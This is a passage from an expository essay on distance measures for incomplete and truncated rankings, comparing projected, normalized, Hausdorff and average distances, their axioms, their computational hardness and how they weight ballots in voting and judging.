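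To see why, compare a ballot that lists only A with one that lists only B. One route between them goes through AB and BA, in steps of length 1.5, 1 and 1.5 on both the pessimistic and the averaged convention. The total of 4 is the exact distance between the two ballots on the pessimistic convention, but on the averaged convention they are only 2.5 apart. The route is too long on the averaged convention because it includes changes that cancel out: naming B in second place lowers C, D and E from 1.5 points to 1, and erasing A raises them again. To get the right distance, the network would need a direct link from A to B, and similar cases would require so many more links that the network would no longer be sparse.

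This is a good mathematical reason for the pessimistic convention, but it doesn't show that voters think this way. The averaged convention has the advantage that every ballot gives the same total number of points, 10 with five candidates, whereas under the pessimistic convention ABC gives 9 and AE only 7. The averaged distance also stays within a factor of 2 of the pair-based distance when ties can occur anywhere in a ranking. The pessimistic distance does so for truncated ballots, but Duchin and Tapp give an example with a large tie at the top where it stays at 2 while the pair-based distance grows without limit. In their experiments, the pair-based and pessimistic distances often led to the same central rankings, so the choice may not matter much for clustering truncated ballots.

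### Separating a missing comparison from a tie

All the distances above treat an unlisted pair as a tie. Bogart's metric for partial orders leaves the pair uncompared but cannot represent a tie.

The distance depends on how we read the ballots. If ABC and AE are truncated ballots on which every listed candidate beats every unlisted one, Bogart's metric gives 4, the same as the tied-last formula. The reversed pairs B–E and C–E add 1 each, and the four pairs ordered on only one ballot add 1/2 each, whether the other ballot is treated as tying them or leaving them uncompared. If the unlisted options are uncompared with everything, as in a survey that showed one person A, B and C and the other A and E, the first person orders only A–B, A–C and B–C, and the second only A–E. No pair is reversed and four pairs are ordered by only one person, so the distance is 2. Whether listed options beat unlisted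 ones therefore matters much more than whether the unlisted ones are tied with each other or uncompared.

*An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings* (Cook, Kress and Seiford, 1986) extends Bogart's metric to allow ties and missing comparisons in the same ranking. With two options, there are four possible opinions: A above B, B above A, a tie, and no comparison. The axioms place both the tie and the missing comparison between the two opposite preferences, so by neutrality each is exactly halfway, at distance 1/2 from either preference. A separate axiom sets the distance between a tie and a missing comparison equal to the distance between a preference and a missing comparison, so it is also 1/2. The theorem is correct, but this last distance is assumed in the axiom.

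In a companion paper, Cook and colleagues describe each ranking with two matrices. One records which pairs the person compared and the other records the preferences, as Ben Amor and Martel (2011) explain in *A New Distance Measure Including the Weak Preference Relation*. This distinguishes a tie from a missing comparison, since the first matrix includes tied pairs but not uncompared ones.

Other researchers have argued that a missing comparison should add more than half as much to the distance as a reversal does. Roy and Slowinski (1993), in *Criterion of distance between technical programming and socio-economic priority*, studied rural water supply systems. Planners had ranked ten villages and farms by how urgently they needed a connection, and each of nine pipeline designs would connect them in a different order. The distance between the two orders was one criterion for choosing a design,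 alongside cost. Some villages and farms were incomparable in the priority order because the criteria for urgency conflicted.

Roy and Slowinski set the distance between opposite preferences at 4 and the distance from a preference to a tie at 2. They call the distance from a tie to "incomparable" x and the distance from a preference to "incomparable" y. The triangle inequality requires 2y ≥ 4 and y ≤ 2 + x, and they also judge that y should be at most 4 and at least x. On the scale used here, where a reversal costs 1, a missing comparison against a preference can then cost anything from 1/2 to 1. They find no argument for making x larger or smaller than 2, or for putting y closer to 2 than to 4, so they set x = 2 and y = 3. A missing comparison then costs 3/4 of a reversal against a preference and 1/2 against a tie. Their conditions rule out the version of the symmetric difference that counts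 a tie as two ordered pairs and a missing comparison as none, because it puts a tie as far from "incomparable" as two opposite preferences are from each other.

Jabeur and colleagues (2004) also appeal to a lack of reasons but reach a different number. They reason that if we know nothing about a pair, "incomparable" should be equally far from a preference, its reverse and a tie. They set this distance at 4/3 and the distance between a preference and its reverse at 5/3, so a missing comparison counts 4/5 as much as a reversal. Ben Amor and Martel build on this scheme by adding a fifth relation for hesitation between a preference and a tie, which they place halfway between the two.

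| Scheme | Preference to tie | Preference to no comparison | Tie to no comparison | ABC and AE, listed beat unlisted | ABC and AE, unlisted uncompared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogart | no ties | 1/2 | no ties | 4 | 2 |
| Cook and colleagues | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Roy and Slowinski | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben Amor and Martel | 0.53 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The 5/6 that Yoo and colleagues report for an older scheme falls in the same range. All of these numbers seem to be conventions, since the argument from lack of reasons gives 3/4 or 4/5 depending on which distances we choose to treat as equal. Ben Amor and Martel's version also no longer agrees with the Kemeny distance on complete rankings, because a tie is no longer halfway between the two strict orders.

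The higher costs are most defensible for cases like the water system, where the planners looked at both options and found no winner. Someone who holds that opinion disagrees to some extent with everyone who has a preference. *A distance for evidential preferences with application to group decision making* attributes the lack of consensus on these values to conflicting interpretations of incomparability, and proposes separating two cases. If a person is indecisive, incomparability is treated as a relation of its own, while if she is undecided, any of the relations remains possible. A fixed cost fits only the indecisive case naturally, because the right distance for an undecided person depends on which preference she would turn out to have.

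Researchers have also used the penalty for CP-nets, which are compact descriptions of conditional preferences such as "if the main course is fish, I prefer white wine". A CP-net represents a partial order over all combinations of choices. Researchers measure the distance between two CP-nets partly to detect when someone's preferences depart from an outside set of priorities, such as a commitment to diversity. The main difficulty is the number of pairs, since ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs.

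### Comparing choices instead of pairs

For every menu of two or more options, Nishimura and Ok compare the sets of options that each person might choose, and count the options that belong to only one of the sets. The cost of a missing comparison then depends on how many choices it leaves open, instead of being set for each pair.

For ABC and AE, their measure reverses the pattern in the table above. The distance is 18 if listed candidates beat unlisted ones, as on a truncated ballot, and 28 if the unlisted options are uncompared, as in the survey case. From the menu {A, B, C, D, E}, for example, both voters would choose A on a truncated ballot. In the survey case, the person who ranked A, B and C might choose A, D or E, and the other might choose A, B, C or D, so three options (B, C and E) belong to only one of the two sets.

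A company that wants to forecast purchases has reason to use such a measure, because a shopper who can't decide between any of the products is unpredictable.

### Whether an omission is a rejection

The tied-last reading of a truncated ballot assumes that the unlisted candidates are level with each other and that every listed candidate beats every unlisted one. An error in the first assumption has a limited effect, because a tie and a missing comparison both count 1/2 against a preference in the standard schemes. The second assumption can create whole reversals. For example, the ballots ABC and AE have only A in common, so neither voter ordered B and E or C and E, but the tied-last reading infers a reversal on both pairs. Changing p doesn't help, because a reversal counts 1 at every value of p.

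Zhang's objection to the tied-last reading concerns the second claim. He argues that counting omissions as defeats may stop a true Condorcet winner from being elected. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters list both X and Y and prefer X, 25 list both and prefer Y, and 35 list Y but not X. On the tied-last reading, Y beats X 60 to 40. Zhang would estimate the result only from voters who ranked both, so X would win 40 to 25.

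His answer is better if the 35 had never heard of X, but if they considered and rejected her, his method discards 35 opinions as real as the other 65.

His method can also go badly wrong when omissions are deliberate. If only five devoted supporters list a fringe candidate, always in first place and followed by all the others, she wins every comparison 5 to 0 and ranks first overall, even though 95 voters left her off. Zhang's confidence intervals should reveal how thin the data are, but they don't do so here. His formula estimates uncertainty from disagreement among the voters who ranked both candidates, so when all five agree, the estimate is zero.

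The voting rules can help to decide between the readings. Where voters may list as many candidates as they like, as in Ireland, stopping early is at least partly a choice, and most people probably list the candidates they like best. If voters may list only three, there is less reason to think they rank the unlisted candidates equally, but still good reason to think they prefer the listed ones, since voters will usually name their favourites. Long lists of little-known candidates are the hardest case, because a voter may leave out someone she would have liked if she had known more about them.

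## Comparing only the options both voters ranked

On the neutral reading, a blank should add nothing to the distance between two rankings. The simplest way to follow this reading is projection, which deletes every option that only one of the rankings includes and compares what is left. For example, the ballots ABCD and BEAD both rank A, B and D, so projection deletes C from the first and E from the second. This leaves ABD and BAD, which differ only in the order of A and B.

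The projected Kemeny–Snell distance is the Kemeny distance between the two shortened rankings, here 1. Researchers had used it since at least 2001 when Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo named it, worked out the axioms behind it and proposed a second version. The normalized projected distance divides by the number of pairs that both people ranked. If they have s options in common,

d_norm(a, b) = d_proj(a, b) / (s(s − 1)/2)

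and the distance is 0 if s is less than 2. ABCD and BEAD have three pairs in common, so their normalized distance is 1/3. The result always lies between 0, for full agreement on the shared options, and 1, for exactly opposite orders.

The ballots ABC and AE from the first section share only A. A single option forms no pairs, so both distances are 0, the same as between identical ballots. The tied-last formula gives a distance of 4.

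### Long and short ballots

The distance is divided because long ballots would otherwise have far more influence on a consensus. A judge who ranks ten objects orders 45 pairs and can add up to 45 to the total distance, while a judge who ranks two can add at most 1. In *An axiomatic distance methodology for aggregating multimodal evaluations*, Escobedo, Moreno-Centeno and Yasmin (2022) combine rankings with numerical scores and try their method on a student paper competition. Judges in such competitions may rank different numbers of entries because of their schedules, their expertise or a conflict of interest, none of which is an obvious reason to give one judge 45 times the influence of another.

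*A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018), an early version of the paper by Yoo and colleagues, gives an example with ten judges and five objects, A to E. Three judges rank only A and B, two only B and C, two only C and D, and two only D and E, always in alphabetical order. The tenth judge ties all five objects. ABCDE, which seems the obvious consensus because it agrees with nine judges on everything they compared, has a total distance of 5 because it breaks all ten ties on the last ballot, at 1/2 each. The ranking that ties everything adds 1/2 for each of the nine short ballots, for a total of 4.5, and is the only optimum. With normalization, the total for ABCDE falls to 0.5, while the all-tied ranking stays at 4.5.

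The tenth judge's power comes largely from pairs such as A and C, which no other judge compared directly. Some of the other judges put A above B and others put B above C, which together imply that A belongs above C. But the distance counts only direct comparisons, so this indirect evidence adds nothing to the count for A and C.

The later version of the paper has a more extreme example with eleven judges. Ten of them gave short ballots that fit the order ABCDE perfectly, and the eleventh ranked all five objects in exactly the reverse order. Two rankings then have a smaller unnormalized total than ABCDE:

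| Possible consensus | Disagreement with the ten short ballots | Distance from the eleventh ballot | Unnormalized total | Normalized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| First solution | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Second solution | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.4 |

The first solution is only 2 away from the lone dissenter's ranking, out of a possible 10. Normalization divides the eleventh judge's column by 10 but doesn't change the other column, because all the disagreements there are with judges who ranked just two objects. ABCDE then easily beats both solutions.

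The consensus ranks every option, so the options it shares with a voter are the ones that voter ranked. Minimizing the total normalized distance is therefore the same as finding a Kemeny ranking in which each comparison on a ballot with k options is weighted by 2/(k(k − 1)). A comparison has weight 1 on a ballot with two options and 1/45 on a ballot with ten.

### Repairing the correlation coefficient

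The coefficient tau-x, which matches the Kemeny distance on complete rankings, has the same weakness. Emond and Mason suggested extending it to incomplete rankings by writing 0 in a ballot's sign matrix for any pair that includes an unranked option. The sum of products then ignores those pairs, but the formula still divides by m(m − 1), which counts every pair. If two ballots share s of the m options, tau-x can only range from −s(s − 1)/(m(m − 1)) to s(s − 1)/(m(m − 1)). A ballot's correlation with itself is therefore 1/3 if it ranks two of three options, and 0.03 if it ranks three of Meath's 14 candidates.

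The scaled tau-x of Yoo and colleagues divides by the number of shared comparisons instead:

scaled τₓ(a, b) = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / (s(s − 1))

It reaches 1 whenever two people agree completely on the options they share, and −1 whenever they strictly rank those options in opposite orders. As on complete rankings, the two products for a shared pair add up to 2 minus four times the pair's contribution to the distance. The whole sum is therefore s(s − 1) − 4d_proj, and dividing by s(s − 1) gives

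d_norm = (1 − scaled τₓ) / 2

For ABCD and BEAD, the scaled tau-x and the distance are both 1/3. For ABC and AE, the coefficient is 0/0, because the two rankings share only A. Setting their distance to 0 treats them as perfectly correlated.

The ranking with the highest total scaled tau-x therefore also has the smallest total normalized distance, and maximizing total unscaled tau-x gives the same ranking as minimizing the total unnormalized projected distance. Emond and Mason had conjectured that no such link existed for incomplete rankings.

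The link also speeds up the search for a consensus. A program can divide each judge's matrix by k(k − 1), sum the results once, and compare each possible consensus with that sum instead of with every ballot. The search is still NP-hard. Yoo and colleagues use a branch-and-bound method, which builds a ranking one object at a time and abandons a partial ranking once its penalty exceeds that of the best complete ranking found so far. It returns every optimal ranking because basing a prize or budget on just one of several would be arbitrary. Yoo (2021), in *Theoretical and Practical Advances in Computational Social Choice and Crowdsourcing*, reports an exact method that solves problems with up to 210 options within ten minutes.

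Neither coefficient suits truncated ballots. The early version of the paper gives an example with 1,000 judges, of whom 999 rank ABC and one ties A with C ahead of B. The consensus is ABC. Erasing the last place from every ballot leaves 999 judges who rank A ahead of B and one who ties A with C. Tau-x then ties A and C for first and puts B last, although 999 judges originally ranked C last. The paper presents this as a failing of tau-x, but normalizing the distance doesn't change the result. A tie between A and C ahead of B agrees with every ballot on the options it lists, so its total distance is 0 with or without normalization, and no other ranking achieves 0. For such ballots, the paper recommends placing all the unlisted options in a tie for the next position, which is the tied-last reading.

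### What the axioms guarantee

Yoo sets the axioms for the normalized distance beside Kemeny and Snell's originals. Symmetry, neutrality and reduction stay the same. The others are:

- *Relevance.* The distance depends only on the options that both judges ranked.
- *Zero distance.* It is 0 exactly when the judges agree on all of those options.
- *Relaxed triangle inequality.* The triangle inequality holds once all three rankings have been cut down to the options that all three judges ranked. The two sides are equal exactly when the middle ranking then lies between the other two.

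- *Normalization.* The distance is at most 1, and reaches 1 only when the shared options are in exactly opposite orders.

The unnormalized distance meets all of these except the last.

Taken literally, reduction and normalization contradict each other. ABC and ACB both put A first, so reduction lets us delete it, and their distance equals that between BC and CB, which is 1. But ABC and ACB are not opposites, so normalization requires a distance below 1, and the formula gives 1/3. The version of reduction that Yoo and colleagues state for scaled tau-x fails on the same rankings, since it gives −1 but the coefficient is 1/3. The axioms are consistent if reduction applies to the number of reversals and the division comes afterwards, which is presumably the intention.

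The relaxed triangle inequality is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't limit the distances an analyst would calculate, because each of those distances uses a different set of options.

Consider the ballots ABC and BAD and the complete ranking ABCD. The two ballots share only A and B, which they rank in opposite order, so their normalized distance is 1, the maximum. ABCD is at distance 0 from the first ballot and 1/3 from the second. If we compare all three rankings only on A and B, the distance between ABCD and the second ballot rises to 1, the other two distances stay the same, and the relaxed inequality holds.

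This failure is worse than the one that projection alone causes. Without normalization, two voters who are both close to a complete compromise ranking must be close to each other, but normalization removes this guarantee. For example, two voters may each rank ten options, share only A and B, and put them in opposite orders. They are then at distance 1, although a complete ranking can be at distance 0 from one of them and 1/45 from the other. As ballots get longer, the distance to the second voter shrinks towards zero, so no constant factor restores the triangle inequality.

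### Tests on simulated judges

Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo first compared the two distances on problems with at most 15 judges and seven objects, small enough that they could check every possible ranking. They gave all the judges the same ranking, or gave a minority the reverse ranking, and then erased objects at random. The normalized distance left fewer rankings tied for best.

Yoo and colleagues considered these cases too extreme to resemble real groups, so they drew ballots from the Mallows model instead. Their parameter φ = e^(−θ) controls how much judges' rankings scatter around the true one, from hardly at all near 0 to completely at random at 1. They associate values up to 0.25 with experts such as grant reviewers, up to 0.5 with university rankings, up to 0.75 with preferences among car brands, and higher values with favourite colours. Two further scenarios combine a majority of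 experts with a minority of other judges. In one, the minority are "spammers" who rank almost at random. In the other, their rankings scatter around the reverse of the true ranking to distort the result.

The tests covered decisiveness, meaning few tied optimal rankings, and voting equity, meaning that long ballots don't dominate. As the data became noisier, scaled tau-x consistently produced fewer tied optimal rankings than tau-x.

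Normalization makes ties rarer, which is convenient but is not evidence of a better answer. Suppose one judge ranks AB and another ranks BAC. Without normalization, ABC, BAC and the ranking that ties A with B ahead of C all have a total distance of 1. With normalization, ABC wins with a total of 1/3, against 1 for BAC, only because the judge who preferred A ranked fewer objects. Unnormalized totals are always multiples of 1/2, so they often coincide. Normalized totals add fractions with different denominators, so exact ties are rarer whether or not the winning ranking is closer to the truth.

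If the goal is to get close to the true ranking, the Mallows model favours the unnormalized distance in the simplest case. Suppose that all judges have the same φ and that each ranks an assigned subset by scattering around its true order, as in one of the two sampling methods that Yoo and colleagues use. If the true ranking has no ties, the probability of a ballot is φ raised to its projected distance from the truth, divided by a constant that depends only on φ and the length of the ballot. The ranking with the smallest unnormalized total distance therefore gives the ballots together the highest probability. Normalization could be justified if judges became less reliable with longer lists. Yoo and colleagues cite research suggesting that objectivity declines as the number of alternatives grows, but normalization gives each comparison on a ten-option ballot a weight of only 1/45, which is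 a large reduction.

### Equal weight for every judge

The normalized distance gives a judge who ranked two options as much total influence as one who ranked ten. Its inventors consider this fair because organizers can't always give every judge the same number of entries. But it also means a minority can outweigh the majority on a pair of options simply because its ballots are shorter.

Suppose two judges rank ABC and a third ranks BAC. The normalized total is 1/3 for ABC and 2/3 for BAC, so A wins. If the third judge erases C from her ballot, her preference for B over A counts 1 instead of 1/3. The total for ABC rises to 1 while BAC stays at 2/3, so B wins. A is still the Condorcet winner, beating B by two votes to one and C by two to none, and the unnormalized distance still puts A first. Normalization therefore violates the Condorcet property. It also violates the free-silence condition,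 since erasing C moved the third ballot farther from ABC. Judges who choose what to rank have a reason to list only the pair they care about most.

In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that give each person a weight depending only on how many pairs she compared. They prove that any such rule satisfying a restricted form of majority rule must give everyone the same weight, which rules out normalization.

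Normalization does better than constant weights when people with compatible preferences act together. Suppose one person reports only that A beats B, and another reports only that C beats D. If both agree to report both preferences, constant weights give each preference two votes instead of one, which doubles their influence. If each ballot's weight is divided by its number of pairs, each preference gets two half votes, the same total as before, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

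The best guide to weighting ballots seems to be why they differ in length. If organizers assign the entries, judges can't gain by leaving some out, so equal weight per judge is reasonable, though each comparison counts for less when a judge ranks more entries. If people choose how many options to rank, equal weight rewards them for ranking fewer, because each of their comparisons then counts for more.

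### Voters with nothing in common

Both projected distances are 0 for any two voters who ranked fewer than two options in common. For example, an Irish voter who lists only one party's candidates is at distance 0 from a voter who lists only its rival's. Yoo and colleagues have a good reply when the aim is a consensus. Their consensus must place every option, so they compare each judge only with rankings that include everything she ranked, never with another judge. A judge who ranked only one option still has no effect on the result.

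The reply doesn't help with tasks that compare voters directly, such as finding a customer's nearest neighbours or choosing cluster centres from the votes cast. If each respondent in the second sushi exercise had been shown ten of the 100 types drawn uniformly at random, about 74% of pairs of respondents would have shared fewer than two types and so been at distance 0. Another 20% would have shared exactly two types, and unless a respondent tied those types, the normalized distance between the pair could only have been 0 or 1. Weighting the draw by restaurant menus makes overlaps more common, but many pairs of respondents would still have little or nothing to compare.

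## Comparing all the complete rankings that the ballots allow

Under the unknown-preference reading, we can compare two voters even if they ranked nothing in common. We list each voter's completions, which are the complete strict rankings that fit her ballot, and compare one voter's completions with the other's.

With five candidates, and assuming that listed candidates beat unlisted ones, the earlier ballot ABC has two completions, ABCDE and ABCED. The ballot AE has six, one for each order of B, C and D. Every completion of ABC ranks B and C above E, while every completion of AE ranks them below E, so the distance is always at least 2. The pair D–E adds 1 if the first voter prefers D to E, and the second voter's order of B, C and D adds between 0 and 3. The distances for the twelve pairs of completions therefore run from 2 to 6.

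There are several ways to reduce the distances between these complete rankings to a single number. *Vergleichen und Aggregieren von partiellen Ordnungen* (Hofmeier 2012) studies every method in the table except the average, which comes from *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy 2013).

| Distance | Definition | ABC and AE |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | the smallest distance between a completion of one ballot and a completion of the other | 2 |
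| Central | the smallest distance within which some completion of one ballot reaches every completion of the other | 3 |
| Average | the mean over all pairs of completions | 4 |
| Hausdorff | the smallest distance within which every completion of either ballot has a partner on the other | 5 |
| Farthest | the largest distance between a completion of one ballot and a completion of the other | 6 |

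The Hausdorff distance, named after the mathematician Felix Hausdorff, measures how far each completion of one ballot is from the nearest completion of the other, and takes the largest of these distances in either direction. Among the completions of AE, AEDCB is the farthest from the other ballot, since its nearest completion there, ABCED, is 5 away. In the other direction, the farthest is ABCDE, which is 3 from AEBCD. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 5. If both ballots are complete and strict, each has only one completion, and all five distances equal the Kemeny distance.

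### Which of them are metrics

The nearest distance is not a metric. An empty ballot allows every ranking, so its nearest distance to any other ballot is 0. As with projection, this breaks the triangle inequality. The nearest distance does meet the free-silence condition, because erasing an option only adds completions, which can't raise the minimum.

Hofmeier defends it by treating the completions as the compromises a voter would accept, so two voters who would both accept the same ranking are at distance zero. On this interpretation a voter need not have a hidden ranking. That makes sense for a committee that has to agree on one order, but less sense for an analyst who wants to group people by opinion, since two people can accept the same compromise and still want different things.

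The average distance is symmetric. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because the inequality holds for any three completions and so holds on average when we draw one completion for each ballot. But an incomplete ballot has a positive distance from itself. With three candidates, a ballot that lists only A has the completions ABC and ACB, which are a distance of 1 apart. Two independent draws differ half the time, so the ballot's distance from itself is 1/2. For a Meath ballot that ranks three of the 14 candidates, the distance from an identical ballot is 27.5.

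Ha and Haddawy accept this, and Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013) repeat the defence in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*: two users who gave the same partial answers may still differ on the rest. I find this convincing for two different people. Changing only each ballot's distance to itself, by setting it to 0, would produce a metric, but it would also treat two voters with identical ballots as agreeing about everything they left blank.

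The average can put a ballot closer to a different ballot than to an identical one. If a respondent ranked A above B and never saw C, her average distance is 8/9 from another respondent who gave the same answer and 2/3 from one who answered ACB. The ACB ranking is known and lies in the middle of the three rankings her ballot allows, whereas the respondent who gave the same answer might hold any of those three.

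The Hausdorff distance is a metric, and according to Hofmeier it is the only one of his four versions that is. Suppose every completion of ballot a is within distance x of some completion of b, and every completion of b is within distance y of some completion of c. Then every completion of a is within x + y of some completion of c. The same argument works from c back to a, so the triangle inequality holds. Different partial orders have different sets of completions, so distinct ballots are a positive distance apart.

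The drawback is that the Hausdorff distance puts incomplete ballots far from complete ones. When one ballot is complete, the Hausdorff distance is its distance to the farthest completion of the other ballot. With two candidates, an empty ballot is therefore at distance 1 from both AB and BA, which are also at distance 1 from each other. A Meath ballot that lists three candidates is at distance 55 from any complete ballot that starts with the same three in the same order. That is twice the minimum for a neutral metric that agrees with the Kemeny distance on complete rankings.

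### Formulas for rankings with ties

Completing a truncated ballot is the same as breaking a tie among the unlisted candidates at the bottom, so the distances depend only on four counts. Let r be the number of pairs that the two ballots rank in opposite order, t₁ the number tied only on the first ballot, t₂ the number tied only on the second, and b the number tied on both.

| Distance | Formula | ABC and AE, 5 candidates | ABC and AE, 14 candidates |
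|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | r | 2 | 2 |
| Kemeny, unlisted tied last | r + (t₁ + t₂)/2 | 4 | 17.5 |
| Hausdorff | r + max(t₁, t₂) | 5 | 23 |
| Average | r + (t₁ + t₂ + b)/2 | 4 | 40 |
| Farthest | r + t₁ + t₂ + b | 6 | 78 |

Bansal and Fernández-Baca use the Hausdorff formula and credit its proof to Fagin and several coauthors. To see why it holds, suppose one player breaks the ties on the first ballot to get as far as possible from the second, and another player then breaks the ties on the second ballot to get as close as possible to the first player's ranking. The first player can order the t₁ pairs tied only on her ballot opposite to the second ballot, and the second player can't change the order of those pairs on his. He can copy her order on every pair that his ballot ties, so these pairs add nothing. The distance is therefore r + t₁. If the players exchange ballots, it is r + t₂,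 and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two.

*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) also defines a half-symmetric version, which averages the two results instead of keeping the larger. For rankings with ties, this gives the Kemeny distance, r + (t₁ + t₂)/2. The penalty of 1/2 for a one-sided tie can therefore also be justified when ties are read as unknown preferences. The Hausdorff distance always lies between the Kemeny distance and twice the Kemeny distance, because the larger of t₁ and t₂ is at least their average and at most their sum.

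With 14 candidates, there are 45 pairs of candidates that neither voter lists. These pairs add nothing to the Kemeny and Hausdorff distances, but each adds 1/2 to the average, for a total of 22.5. If both voters have opinions on all 14 candidates, including those they didn't list, and every order of the unlisted candidates is equally likely, the average of 40 is the better estimate of how far apart the voters are.

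As with Bogart's metric, these differences do not matter when the only aim is to find a strict consensus. Each pair that a truncated ballot ties adds 0 to the nearest distance, 1/2 to the average distance and 1 to the Hausdorff distance, whichever strict ranking is the consensus, so all three distances pick the same rankings.

### Options that could belong anywhere

Suppose ABC and AE come from a survey that showed one person only A, B and C and the other only A and E. ABC then has 20 completions and AE has 60. The nearest distance drops from 2 to 0, because some complete rankings, such as ABCDE, fit both answers. The average rises to about 4.4 and the Hausdorff distance falls to 4. Two random rankings of five options are 5 apart on average, so an average of 4.4 mostly reflects how little we know about the two people's preferences.

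Summing over pairs of options gives the average distance without listing all 1,200 pairs of completions. If the first voter prefers x to y with probability p and the second does with probability q, the pair x, y adds p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) to the average. If a voter ranked k options, an option she never saw is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps, so it beats her i-th choice with probability i/(k + 1). D therefore beats the first voter's favourite, A, with probability 1/4 and her last choice, C, with probability 3/4.

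These probabilities also affect the consensus. Suppose the only vote puts A above B and leaves C unseen. By the nearest distance, ABC, ACB and CAB are equally good. By the average, ACB is best, with a distance of 2/3 against 1 for the other two, and by the Hausdorff distance it is also best, with 1 against 2. C ends up in the middle because, wherever the voter would have placed it, ACB disagrees with the voter's ranking on at most one pair.

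The nearest distance also differs from the projected distance, because preferences are transitive. Compare the ranking ABCDE with a ballot that puts D above A, from a voter who has not seen B, C or E. The projected distance is 1, for the pair A and D. But the voter must also disagree with ABCDE about B, since she either puts B above A or puts A above B and therefore D above B, and both are reversals. The same is true of C, so the nearest distance is 3. Projection does not count the disagreements about B and C, although they follow from her answer.

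### How hard the distances are to compute

For rankings with ties, the formulas above make all these distances easy to compute except the central one, which they don't cover. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, compute the nearest and Hausdorff distances in time proportional to n log n for n options. They also prove that both distances are hard to compute for general partial orders, even if one of the two ballots is complete. Deciding whether the nearest distance is at most some number k is then NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the Hausdorff distance is greater than k.

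The proof starts from a drawing problem. If two rankings are written as parallel rows and a line joins the two places of each option, two lines cross exactly when the rankings put those two options in opposite orders, so minimizing the distance means minimizing crossings. Arranging a set of four-pointed stars between two rows with as few crossings as possible is known to be NP-hard. Brandenburg and colleagues turn each star into a list of 12 options in a fixed order and leave options from different lists uncompared. Eight of the 12 are there only to add crossings when two lists are interleaved, so the best completion keeps each list together, and the order of the lists solves the drawing problem.

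A ranking's distances to ABCDE and to its reverse, EDCBA, have a fixed sum, so the completion farthest from ABCDE is the one nearest to EDCBA. Finding the farthest completion is therefore as hard as finding the nearest, which gives the result for the Hausdorff distance.

Brandenburg and colleagues give a fast method that finds a completion at most twice as far from a complete ranking as the nearest one. It solves a relaxed version of the problem in which a pair may be partly in each order, then repeatedly picks one option and sorts the others before or after it. The journal version, *Comparing and aggregating partial orders with Kendall tau distances* (Gleißner, Hofmeier and Brandenburg, 2013), adds that computing the nearest distance is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time grows steeply only with some particular quantity and not with the number of options. In related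 results in *Ranking chain sum orders*, one such quantity is the distance itself, so this approach works well when the ballot nearly fits the ranking.

*Ranking chain sum orders* studies ballots made of several separate lists with no comparisons between them, such as the answers to "A or B?" and "C or D?". Finding the nearest distance from such a ballot to a complete ranking is easy if the number of lists is bounded or no list has more than two options. It is NP-complete when lists may have 12 options, and also for the partial order that a knockout tournament produces.

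Finding a consensus is harder still. With two voters, it is trivial if both rank everything, but if one vote is a partial order, finding the consensus with the smallest total nearest distance is NP-complete. For the Hausdorff distance, the problem is coNP-hard with two voters and both NP-hard and coNP-hard with four, so there is probably no quick way to check a proposed answer. Brandenburg and colleagues left open the case of a single voter, which requires finding the centre of her completions, as ACB was for the ballot that ranked only A and B.

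The average distance is hard to compute exactly because counting the completions of a general partial order is #P-complete. Ha and Haddawy estimate it by sampling completions. Their sampler starts from any completion and repeatedly picks two adjacent candidates at random, swapping them with probability 1/2 if the ballot allows it. After enough steps, every completion is almost equally likely.

They tried the method in a film recommender. Ten graduate students gave full preferences over 50 films, and the program then simulated questioning one of them from the start. Before the first answer, all ten stored records were equally far away, and as answers came in, the set of closest matches shrank towards the student's own record. The test was easy because the right match was always in the database. Ha and colleagues later reported that a successor system gave more accurate recommendations with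 this distance than with Pearson's correlation.

### Completing ballots toward a given ranking

The hardness results do not apply to one common kind of incomplete ballot, in which a voter ranks some of the candidates strictly and the others may go anywhere. *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation* (Jain and Thakur, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for filling in every such ballot so that it is as close as possible to a given complete ranking X.

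Their method rests on a simple fact: in the best completion, the unranked candidates appear in the same order as in X. If two of them stood the other way round, exchanging them would bring the ballot closer to X. The program therefore takes the unranked candidates in X's order and inserts them one at a time. Each goes into the leftmost gap that minimizes the distance to X, but never ahead of those already inserted. For X = ABCDE and the ballot that puts D above A, it works like this:

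| Candidate inserted | Reversals with D and A, by gap (before D, between, after A) | Ballot so far |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 2, 1 | BDA |
| C | 1, 2, 1 | BCDA |
| E | 2, 1, 0 | BCDAE |

BCDAE is at distance 3 from ABCDE, which equals the smallest distance found earlier. Here there is one list, so the method only has to find a place in it for each remaining candidate. The hard partial orders contain many long lists, and it is difficult to decide how to interleave them.

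By the symmetry described above, the same method finds the completion farthest from X if we complete the ballot toward X's reverse. For this ballot the farthest completion is EDCBA, at distance 10, so the true distance to ABCDE is somewhere from 3 to 10. Ha and Haddawy proposed reporting such an interval instead of a single number. Under their cautious rule, one ballot counts as closer than another only if its largest possible distance is below the other's smallest. The rule makes no assumption about how likely the completions are, but with ballots this short it will rarely determine which is closer.

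Jain and Thakur study the problem as a form of manipulation, so the result should be read as the best case for X. If 100 people ranked only A and B, with A first, the totals for ABC, ACB and CAB are all 0, because the method completes the same ballots differently for each ranking it evaluates. A low total also doesn't make X the Kemeny ranking, since another ranking may have a lower total on the same completed ballots. Whether some set of completions would make X a Kemeny ranking is a separate question, and Jain and Thakur list its complexity as open.

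### Weighting the completions

Averaging over the completions requires a weight for each one, and equal weights are an assumption about the voter. Hofmeier gives an example in which they seem wrong. A supporter of one party who has never heard of its third candidate would probably still prefer him to every candidate of the other parties, but equal weights make every position in her ranking equally likely for him.

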